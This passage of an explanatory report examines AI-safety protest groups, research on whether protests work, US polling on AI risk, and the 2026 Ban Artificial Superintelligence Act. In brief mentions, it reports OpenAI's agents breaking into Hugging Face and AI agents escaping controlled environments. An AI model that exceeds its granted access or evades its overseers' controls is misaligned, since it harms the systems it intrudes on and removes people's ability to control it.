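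| Stop the AI Race | Marches on company offices | AI chief executives | Each promises a conditional pause | The companies | All leading companies stop together |
| Pull the Plug | Marches and disrupted events | People with any grievance about AI | They demand a say | Citizens' assemblies | Whatever rules the assemblies choose |
| Evitable | Informing and organising the public | The public | People refuse to accept the risk | Governments | An end to advanced AI chips and chip factories |
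| Irreplaceable | Walkouts and coalition-building | Students, unions, progressive groups | Candidates in 2028 have to take a position | Congress | Binding federal rules by 2030 |

### The steps most groups share

In most of these plans, people learn of the danger, notice that others are worried too, and then demand action. Politicians respond, and enough governments agree on limits to stop companies from avoiding them by moving their work abroad. Stop the AI Race pressures the companies directly instead of going through politicians.

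When people notice that others share their concern, it becomes the "common knowledge" that the Center for AI Safety wanted in 2023. Miotti, posting as Andrea, called this a big part of ControlAI's approach. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI explains its importance with an example from his years in finance. A fund manager who makes the same bets as everyone else can survive a bad year because clients blame the market, but one who loses money on an unusual bet also loses clients. A politician who privately fears AI faces the same risk as the second manager until enough other people voice that fear publicly.

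People who worry about AI don't automatically act on it. PauseAI cites the sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and some experience of organising. If the same holds for AI, local groups may recruit a larger share of the people they reach than videos watched alone, even though videos inform people more efficiently.

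PauseAI also expects to need a shock that sets off a sudden surge of participation and briefly makes an otherwise impossible policy possible. It calls such a surge a "moment of the whirlwind", a phrase from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, it looked like it could be such a shock. But the crowds that reporters described that autumn still numbered in the hundreds at most, so either the shock was too small or the groups were not ready for it.

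### Four disagreements

The groups disagree about whom to persuade first. PauseAI starts with voters, and it tells a story in which an adviser from ControlAI briefs a European politician and fails to win them over. ControlAI has evidence that briefings can work by themselves, since about half of the uncommitted British lawmakers it met later signed its statement. But the government did not act, which is roughly what PauseAI would have predicted. ControlAI's list of signatories may also provide some of the political cover that PauseAI wants from voters, because a nervous MP can point to a hundred colleagues who have signed.

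The groups also disagree about whether to ask for regulation, a pause or a ban. MIRI fears that lawmakers will bargain any request down to something useless. Whether it is right depends on whether a weak law makes a stronger one more or less likely. A licensing system for large training runs could give governments the inspectors and records they would need for a halt, but it could also let politicians say they had dealt with the problem.

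The groups differ on whether to campaign on jobs, children and electricity bills, which are easier to talk about than extinction. PauseAI called its second international campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" and used worries about employment to start conversations about catastrophe. By PauseAI's account, the French chapter recruited six partner organisations, collected more than seventy testimonies and held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities. PauseAI expects a movement of people defending their own interests to grow faster than one acting for future generations.

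People who join PauseAI over jobs might settle for something other than a pause. A translator who joins because software is taking her work might leave if she is offered compensation, which would cost a government much less than a pause. PauseAI could gauge this risk by checking, six months after these recruits join, how many have written to anyone about extinction.

The groups disagree about breaking the law, which Stop AI does deliberately and PauseAI forbids. PauseAI sees its marches as a way to show that the movement is respectable, united, numerous and committed, not as rebellion. It follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought politicians take notice of movements that display these qualities. Social scientists have studied whether protests work and whether disruption makes them less effective.

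### Rain on the Tea Party

It is hard to tell whether protests change politics or simply break out when politics is already changing. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to separate the two. The conservative Tea Party movement held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009, the American tax deadline, drawing between 440,000 and 810,000 people. It rained on some of the rallies, and after adjusting for how likely rain was in each county in April, the researchers could treat rain that day as chance. If politics then differed between wet and dry counties, differences in turnout at the rallies were the likely reason.

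Rain roughly halved attendance. In the congressional elections of 2010, Republicans won about 12 more votes for each additional protester, though the margin of error runs from about 4 to 21. The rallies also affected how sitting members of Congress voted. On the 24 votes that a conservative organisation scored in 2010, members from districts without rain cast about one more conservative vote than members from rainy districts. The researchers repeated the analysis for other dates between 1980 and 2008, when there were no rallies, and never found an effect as large.

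One weakness is that dry weather may also have brought better press coverage, which would then account for some of the 12 votes attributed to the extra protester. This casts more doubt on the exact number than on the finding that the rallies mattered.

Madestam and colleagues doubt that the rallies worked mainly by revealing what people already thought. Politicians can't learn anything about local opinion from rain on the day of a rally, and the effect on voting in Congress did not fade as other information became available. The researchers think people met at the rallies, formed local groups and then persuaded their neighbours. Dry weather at a 2009 rally also roughly doubled attendance at the following year's rally. This supports PauseAI's investment in local groups, but suggests that a march may be more valuable for recruiting organisers than for showing politicians how much support there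 is.

The result applies only partly to AI. On average, the 2009 rallies drew 0.16 percent of the population. The same share today would be about 550,000 Americans, but only about 400 people joined the San Francisco march in July 2026. Tea Party supporters also had an obvious way to act on their views, voting Republican, while someone who wants superintelligence banned often cannot tell which candidate to support. And the measured change in Congress, one vote in 24, was much smaller than a treaty with China would be, and came mostly on questions where conservatives already knew what they wanted.

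Irreplaceable's walkout in October 2026 is the closest AI equivalent, and a researcher could repeat the rainfall study with it. But if turnout at most sites was as low as it was outside OpenAI's office, the effect would almost certainly be too small to detect.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied whether peaceful and violent black-led protests in the United States had different effects. He compared how counties voted in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, counting a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. In overwhelmingly white counties, nearby peaceful protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent ones lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

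Wasow also used rain to study the 137 violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. Where dry weather made violence more likely that week, Democrats did about 6 to 8 points worse in November. Rain earlier or later in the month, when there were few protests, made no clear difference. In his simulations of the election without those violent protests, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon about three times out of four.

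He thinks newspaper coverage explains much of the contrast. Reporters tended to write about rights when protesters were peaceful, even if the police attacked them, and about riots when protesters used violence. Peaceful protests also predicted what newspapers put on their front pages and what members of Congress talked about the next day, which is encouraging for small groups that want to get a subject discussed.

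Ryan Enos, another political scientist, warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the findings too readily to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. The findings apply even less directly to AI, because AI protesters are warning about something that has not happened. Civil rights protesters were demanding rights that they could see other citizens enjoying, and television viewers could watch the police beating them.

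Wasow's study supports the groups' rule against violence, and the attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's house shows why they need one. The study provides much less evidence about Stop AI's blockades. Many peaceful protests in the 1960s were illegal, including lunch counter sit-ins, so the study cannot show that nonviolent lawbreaking drives people away.

### What disruption does to support

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments that come closer to that question, three of them with a plan registered in advance. They had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. The researchers described movements such as animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, and varied how extreme the protesters' actions were. They counted an action as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, for example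 blocking a highway or damaging property. Participants supported the movements less when the protesters' actions were extreme.

Feinberg and colleagues found in *The Activist's Dilemma: Extreme Protest Actions Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* that extreme protests can reduce support even among natural sympathisers. The dilemma is that these protests also attract more attention. The finding is good evidence for Fournes's warning against direct action. But participants gave their opinions straight after reading about a protest, whereas most people never hear about a small lawful one. A group that hardly anyone has heard of also has little support to lose.

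A researcher could test in the same way how Stop AI's blockade, with its padlocked door, affects people's opinions. The study would show some people a report of the blockade and others a report of a lawful march, then ask both groups what they think of a ban on superintelligence.

Disruption might help a group's moderate allies even if the group itself loses supporters. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. People supported a moderate faction more when they had also read about a radical one, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison.

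Radical tactics produced the contrast, but a radical agenda did not. MIRI and PauseAI US both hope that asking for a great deal will make smaller requests look sensible, and the experiments don't support this. They measured immediate reactions, though, and an idea might still become familiar over several years. On this evidence, PauseAI could benefit from Stop AI's blockades, but ControlAI would gain little from MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt.

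The benefit also requires the public to tell the factions apart. The experiments presented two distinct groups, but PauseAI is easy to confuse with others because it has shared a march and a name with them. People who see them all as "AI protesters" will react as participants did in the earlier experiments and think less of every group.

### The 3.5 percent figure

Activists in many movements cite a finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth that no campaign in her data failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. She and Maria Stephan had compared campaigns around the world between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

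These campaigns wanted to bring down a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. A dictator falls when soldiers and officials stop obeying, and a crowd of millions can persuade them to stop. But an AI company can keep training models while millions protest, as long as its engineers, customers and suppliers carry on. The number may have little relevance to campaigns for a new law in a democracy.

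Chenoweth's figure also describes a pattern in past cases, and very few campaigns grew that large. Some of those probably grew because they were already winning and joining had become safe. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain, where the government survived a larger uprising, and calls the figure a rule of thumb. Most campaigns that succeeded did so without reaching it.

The 3.5 percent threshold would mean about 2.4 million people on the streets in Britain and about 12 million in the United States. It covers only people who take part, so a poll in which 60 percent want a ban on superintelligence doesn't count toward it. No AI safety group is close enough for the exact threshold to matter.

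None of this research tests the last step, in which states agree with one another. PauseAI points out that countries restricted human cloning without much of a public movement, but argues that AI is different because companies and governments have far stronger reasons to continue developing it. That is plausible, but it suggests only that public pressure is necessary, not that it would be enough.

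### Would campaigning polarise the issue?

Some people who share the groups' fears would prefer them to keep quiet, partly because they worry that a mass movement will turn AI safety into one party's cause, which the other party then opposes. The Tea Party study gives some reason for this worry. The rallies worked by mobilising one side, winning votes for Republicans with no clear effect on the number of Democratic votes. A partisan movement can pass a domestic law when its party is in power, but it would have more trouble with a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the US Senate and has to outlast the president who signs it.

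The groups answer that they recruit across parties. The Future of Life Institute put Steve Bannon and Susan Rice on the same list, and PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament had speakers from four political families. PauseAI adds that parties and governments are already taking fixed positions on AI, partly because they expect to profit from it. If so, campaigners who stayed silent would leave the industry to describe the issue to both parties.

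This reply is strong for the Future of Life Institute and weaker for Irreplaceable, whose partners are mostly progressive organisations. PauseAI says that one way it could fail is by looking like Luddites, and that this reputation would take a long time to undo.

### Would it cost other people their access?

Officials and companies may stop inviting AI safety experts if they associate the experts with talk of doom or with moral attacks on staff. MIRI accepted that risk for itself, but researchers at quieter organisations, who did not agree to it, could also lose invitations because of MIRI's tone.

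PauseAI expects public pressure to work through a division of labour. It uses a scheme by the activist Bill Moyer, in which a movement needs ordinary citizens, organisers, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels. PauseAI sees itself as an organiser and ControlAI and MIRI as reformers. On this view, a think tank can keep its good relations with a ministry while other groups apply public pressure, which gives the ministry more reason to listen to the think tank.

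ControlAI's record suggests that talking plainly about extinction does not put off most lawmakers who agree to a meeting. The group has met hardly any ministers, but nobody outside government knows whether its message is the reason. The experiments on radical flanks are also somewhat reassuring, but they measured public opinion, and officials deciding whom to invite may be more cautious.

The objection is most convincing when applied to companies. PauseAI counts researchers' resignations over safety among the signals that could persuade politicians, but talk of "Nuremberg trials" may make researchers hesitate to speak out. Former employees could say whether campaigners made it easier or harder for them to leave.

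### Would a halt hand the lead to rivals?

If voters force their own government to stop, other countries may overtake it. The groups reply that they are asking for an international agreement. Miotti argues, in effect, that a lead in a technology nobody can control is not worth having.

Miotti's reply holds only if nobody can control the system. An official who distrusts Beijing and thinks American engineers would probably be able to control it has a reason to race. The reply also applies only to superintelligence, and weaker AI could still give a country a military or economic advantage. ControlAI's ban wouldn't cover weaker military and scientific AI, whereas PauseAI's halt begins just above GPT-4. A country that obeyed ControlAI's ban would therefore fall less far behind a rival that cheated than one that obeyed PauseAI's halt.

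PauseAI argues that China is less committed to a race than American politicians assume. It notes that a Communist Party meeting in 2024 called for systems to oversee AI safety, that the Chinese government added loss of control to the risks listed in a framework in 2025, and that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophe. It also reports evidence against this view, including a plan for a $295 billion network of data centres and a survey in which 87 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

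The groups' shared approach relies on worried voters influencing politicians who want to be re-elected. It is hardest to apply in China, whose leaders do not face competitive elections. PauseAI wants to build chapters and partnerships in Asia but had no organised presence there in mid-2026. Public pressure could push the US government to propose a deal and could reassure China's leaders that Americans wanted one. Those leaders would still need their own reasons to accept, such as fear of losing control of AI or of falling further behind in the race.

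## Measuring audiences and changes in public opinion

Most of the groups expect worried voters to put pressure on politicians. To tell if this is working, they would need to know whether voters have become more worried and whether campaigning is the reason. But they mostly publish figures that are easier to collect.

### What each measure can show

Views are the weakest measure, because viewing takes no effort. Jacob Coxon's 8 September 2026 post on X announcing that he had left Anthropic drew more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Viewing time and book sales are better signs of interest, though buyers leave many books unread.

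A signature shows that someone agreed with a text when they signed it. Nobody counts the people who read the text and didn't sign, so even 100,000 signatures cannot show what share of the public agrees. Sign-ups are more useful because the group can later ask those people to do something harder. Repeated participation is more useful still, but attendance figures don't show it. A march of 300 people could consist of 300 newcomers or the same 300 as last time. Groups could publish how many of the people who joined in a given month were still active three months later.

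Outsiders also have trouble checking what groups claim about themselves. That November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) collected summaries of the grassroots groups, but warned that the groups had written most of them and that nobody had independently verified the claims.

All these figures describe a campaign's own audience. A poll of a representative sample also includes people who have never heard of the campaign, so it can measure attitudes across the country. Whether those attitudes affect votes depends on salience, meaning how important people consider the issue compared with others. Salience is closest to what the groups need, but it is also the hardest to measure.

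### Four questions that pollsters have repeated

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. Four American series are still useful, because the pollsters kept the same question:

- Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its latest survey reached 3,488 adults in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).
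- Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The results are in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).
- Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm or good in people's own day-to-day lives. The latest figures are in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- YouGov (2023) began asking people in April of that year how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

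The table gives the percentage of American adults who chose the worried answer. The YouGov figures combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned. A dash means the surveys cited here give no national figure for that year.

| Series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 (June) |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 40 | — | 31 | 39 |
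| Quinnipiac University: more harm in daily life | — | — | 44 (April) | 55 (March), 53 (September) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46 (April), 43 (November) | 36 (November–December) | 37 (March), 43 (June) | — |

Pew's national figure for general concern about AI was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, so almost all of the rise came by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The figure has barely changed since, although most of the campaigns started in those years. If the campaigns raised concern, the effect was too small to show in Pew's figure by June 2026.

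Adults under 30 are an exception. Among them, 42 percent were more concerned than excited in 2023 and 55 percent in 2026. Campaigners could have contributed to the increase, but so could the job market. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years.

Quinnipiac's poll series covers the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the biggest change came earlier. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who think AI is likely to harm them rose 11 points in the year to March. By late September, after the break-in and Coxon's resignation, the share was two points lower than in March.

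Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the summer. The share was 71 percent in a May YouGov poll for The Economist (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*) and 64 percent in an October AP-NORC poll (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). The pollsters and questions differed, so the two numbers do not show a fall, but they make a large rise over the summer unlikely.

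### Belief in extinction

YouGov's question about extinction is the closest to the campaigners' main subject. YouGov polled 20,810 adults in April 2023, five days after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME. YouGov (2023) found slightly less concern among 1,989 adults that November. At the end of 2024, 36 percent of 1,110 adults were concerned, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern about extinction therefore seems to have fallen during the first year and a half of campaigning.

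It had recovered to 43 percent by June 2025, according to YouGov (2025). That survey of 1,112 citizens had a margin of error of about 4 points, so part of the 6-point rise since March could be chance.

More recently, concern has risen among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Campaigning doesn't easily explain this split, because the Future of Life Institute had worked hard to recruit conservatives such as Bannon. Donald Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may explain more of it. Conservatives might also have become less worried without that outreach.

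The question doesn't separate people who are "concerned" because they think extinction is likely from those who are concerned because it would be terrible, however unlikely. When YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI, 41 percent were concerned that it would end the human race. In a 2023 survey about nine possible causes of extinction, including an alien invasion, YouGov found that one in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. Some of the worry about AI in these polls is probably general unease.

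Questions about likelihood are clearer, but the answers vary widely with the wording. In the nine-cause survey, 44 percent thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, in a question that gave no deadline. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults that April to follow up YouGov's survey. It estimated that 22 percent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 percent within ten.

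The same caution applies to the numbers from September 2026. Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with than the claim that AI will end the human race. However, 38 percent were very concerned, about twice the share in YouGov's surveys of 2023 and 2025. The softer wording may explain some of this gap, and that month's news may explain some of the rest. Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 percent).

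### How wording changes support for a pause

In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026, 48 percent favoured pausing AI development to reduce the risks and 31 percent favoured continuing, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down.

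Many people who want slower progress will choose a pause if the only alternative is to carry on. A campaigner could therefore claim 30 percent support, 48 percent, or, by adding together Quinnipiac's two groups, 77 percent. The 30 percent figure is probably the fairest for PauseAI, because it describes a halt that ends when a condition is met. A complete stop is even less popular, and very few people wanted one in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which is based on a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most respondents also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, so a question that mentioned China would probably find less support for a pause.

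In spring 2023, YouGov found 69 percent in favour of a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", after telling respondents that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter asking for one. The drop from 69 to 48 percent is therefore poor evidence that support has fallen.

Campaigns that pay for polls can choose the questions and their order. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the American advocacy group Demand Progress, reports the results of a poll of 2,000 adults. Seventy-six percent said companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. The question did not mention any costs, and the one listed just above it mentioned biological weapons and blackmail.

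Quinnipiac, a neutral pollster, also found support for safety rules, with 86 percent of respondents wanting companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Meeting a standard is a milder demand than proving safety, and Quinnipiac asked almost a year later. Even so, the comparison suggests that safety rules are popular even without leading questions, whereas support for a pause varies much more with the options people are given.

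The Future of Life Institute also paid for a poll before its superintelligence statement. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that interviews with 2,000 adults ended on 5 October 2025. The statement appeared on 22 October. Such a poll can test a campaign's message as well as measure opinion. The institute would learn more about its own influence by repeating the same questions a year later.

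### Experiments with warnings

Researchers can also survey people before and after showing them a warning. In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked people which events might cause human extinction, showed them a news article or video about AI, and then asked again. More people named AI afterwards.

This open question is useful because people have to think of AI themselves. But someone who has just watched a video about AI can easily guess what the researchers want to hear. The result shows that people understood the warning, but it is much weaker evidence that they would still be worried months later.

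Critics of the campaigns also worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, disinformation and job losses. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, researchers at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risk, about immediate harms or about the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms, which was greater to begin with.

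This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. It is a weaker answer to critics who are thinking of institutions, because newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. An article or debate about superintelligence may still replace one about facial recognition. Comparing the subjects of articles and debates before and after a campaign would test this better.

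### Support and salience

When poll respondents rate the importance of several AI problems separately, all of the problems tend to look important. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, or between AI and other issues such as food prices.

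It is better to ask people to name the most important problem facing the country without giving them a list. If the share who answer "AI" rises and stays up after news coverage fades, politicians have a reason to notice. Pollsters would also need to ask what people mean by "AI", since a voter who chooses a candidate because of a data centre near her home may not care about superintelligence.

AI probably became more salient in 2026. Data centres featured in major races before the midterm elections, and Coxon appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Formosa Deportiva that handing out flyers outside Brixton station had never been easier. Yet many people who stopped to talk were worried about schools or sloppy office work, and he heard about "killing everyone" mostly from young people. Salience affects elections only if voters see a difference between candidates, and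 few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI.

Pollsters at The Argument worried that it might take a crisis to make AI a leading issue. One of them compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022. Public worry about AI might similarly have little effect on elections for years and then suddenly matter a great deal.

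### Why 681 people signed up in a week

PauseAI's volunteer numbers show how quickly events can turn existing worry into action. The group reports that weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face break-in, which implies about 50 before it and fits its earlier figure of about 200 applications a month. It reports 681 sign-ups in the week of Coxon's resignation, nearly fourteen times the original rate.

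Events are the obvious explanation for the two jumps. PauseAI had been campaigning for three years, and both jumps coincided with news it had not created. Other people had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings and received much less attention. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* mentions Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 saying that the "world is in peril". PauseAI and ControlAI already existed then, but by September people had heard months of news about companies losing control of their agents. Coxon's warning was also blunter than Sharma's and gave a date, the end of the decade.

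There was much other news the week he resigned, including the AI chief executives' calls for slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* attributes the pressure on lawmakers to these calls and Coxon's post. Many worried people would have been looking for something to do even without PauseAI's efforts.

Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity that usually campaigns about green belt land, saw its list of supporters grow from 400 to 4,000 as people objected to data centres. It grew without PauseAI's message, which shows that interest in AI was growing widely. But its new supporters had a local grievance, with at least 21 data centres planned in Scotland, so the comparison cannot show how much PauseAI would have grown without campaigning.

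PauseAI may still have contributed. In the same week, it organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin, which could have brought in some of the 681. It also had a website, local groups and people to answer emails, and a frightened person is more likely to become an activist if they find a meeting nearby. Transformer reported that PauseAI's London protests had already been growing before the summer.

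Campaigners may also have helped make Coxon's resignation a major event. He told a reporter that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Researchers at non-profits quickly spread his message, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. His critics see this as evidence of a coordinated plot. Asking for advice is weak evidence of a plot, but it means the resignation was not entirely independent of the movement.

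Many of the new volunteers probably already had doubts about AI, and the news persuaded them to act. The jump in sign-ups does not mean that fourteen times as many people had become worried, since Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life hardly changed between March and September. PauseAI could test this explanation by asking the volunteers when they first became worried, when they first heard of the group, and what made them sign up.

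### Separating events from organising

PauseAI already has some of the data needed to work out what caused the rise in sign-ups. Daily figures would show whether it began within hours of Coxon's post or only when the protests started. If it began before anyone had announced the protests, they could not have caused the first part of it. Comparing cities with and without protests would also help, although PauseAI probably chose cities where it was already strong.

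An experiment would deal with that problem. PauseAI could group 60 towns in one country into 30 pairs of similar towns and randomly choose one from each pair. When the next big AI story broke, organisers would hold stalls, deliver leaflets and run a public meeting in the chosen towns, and do nothing extra in the others. People in both sets of towns would see the same national news, so a clear difference in sign-ups would probably come from the organising.

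The researchers should count people who join any AI group, because an increase in PauseAI volunteers alone might only reflect people moving from its allies. Three months later, they could count how many were still taking part and ask a random sample of people in every town to name the country's most important problem.

The experiment would need a lot of sign-ups. If 681 sign-ups were spread evenly over PauseAI's 17 countries, each country would have only about 40. Even with 100 sign-ups in one country, chance alone could easily produce a split of 60 to 40 between the two sets of towns. PauseAI could therefore detect only an effect that raised sign-ups by about half or more, unless it combined the results of several news events.

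Researchers could measure opinion with an existing panel. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions about AI of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and of 1,320 in June and July. Another round would show how much attitudes changed after the summer, but it could not separate the effects of the campaigns from those of the news, because everyone in the country had heard the same news by then.

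The experiment in towns would also not measure the effects of national work, such as spreading Coxon's post. For the post, researchers could trace who shared it in the first few hours, before television networks became interested. If most of the early audience came through people at campaign groups, those groups deserve some credit for the attention that followed.

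## Effects on legislation and on AI companies

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The bill would ban superintelligence, as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want, and pause other advanced AI, as PauseAI wants. This makes it the best American case for judging whether campaigns change legislation.

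### What the bill would ban

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The later wording requires AI to exceed human performance across "most domains", according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of their press release. An AI that only equalled a competent person at many tasks could have been illegal under the first wording but not under the second. Under either version, an AI also counts as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

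The bill also covers weaker systems. It lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

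Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. It points out that the sponsors said in their own press release that current models can hack into computers and automate research, both of which are on the list. The argument looks right, but the sponsors intended at least part of that effect. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans.

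### The pause, the regulator and the penalties

The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

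These rules could conflict with the ban on precursors. If a company discovered that its released chatbot could help someone design a biological weapon, it could not legally keep the chatbot as it is, but the pause would forbid retraining it to remove the ability. The sponsors want the new department to supervise such removals, but the pause would begin before the department existed. Unless the bill makes an exception, the company might have to delete the model.

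*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Nobody would have to show first that advanced AI was safe. PauseAI is asking for something much stricter, a halt that lasts until developers can guarantee safety. A president who favoured rapid development could shorten the pause by filling the department quickly and approving light rules. Leaving posts empty could prolong it.

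After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution.

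### Bills that ask for less

Several other 2026 bills would regulate AI without banning superintelligence. WLRN reported the first four in the table, and said the third and fourth were still being prepared in mid-September.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent audits; the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
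| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers must keep a way to shut down advanced systems |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | A federal standards agency writes guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Revision of a 2023 Senate bill | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Companies must reduce harms from their models, according to Politico's unnamed sources |
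| Data Center Moratorium Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | No new data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law |

The first four have support from both parties, but the leading sponsors of the superintelligence ban are both on the left. The Frontier Act's power to suspend development could give campaigners part of what they want. A government that could stop one dangerous project would have some of the staff and legal authority needed for a wider halt.

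Some of this work started before the summer's incidents. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the Frontier Act as one part of a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan had already released. Lieu signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023, three years before he introduced his bill. This shows an early interest in the danger, but he may have signed because he was already worried.

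In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the bills, citing AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### Trump and the new Congress

Donald Trump opposes even the milder approach of licensing. The Sanders bill would require companies to get a licence before releasing a new model, but Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences of this kind. According to Common Dreams, he told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He also said that official documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If the new name catches on, some voters may mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on all AI.

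Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Neither version of the ban had left committee. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

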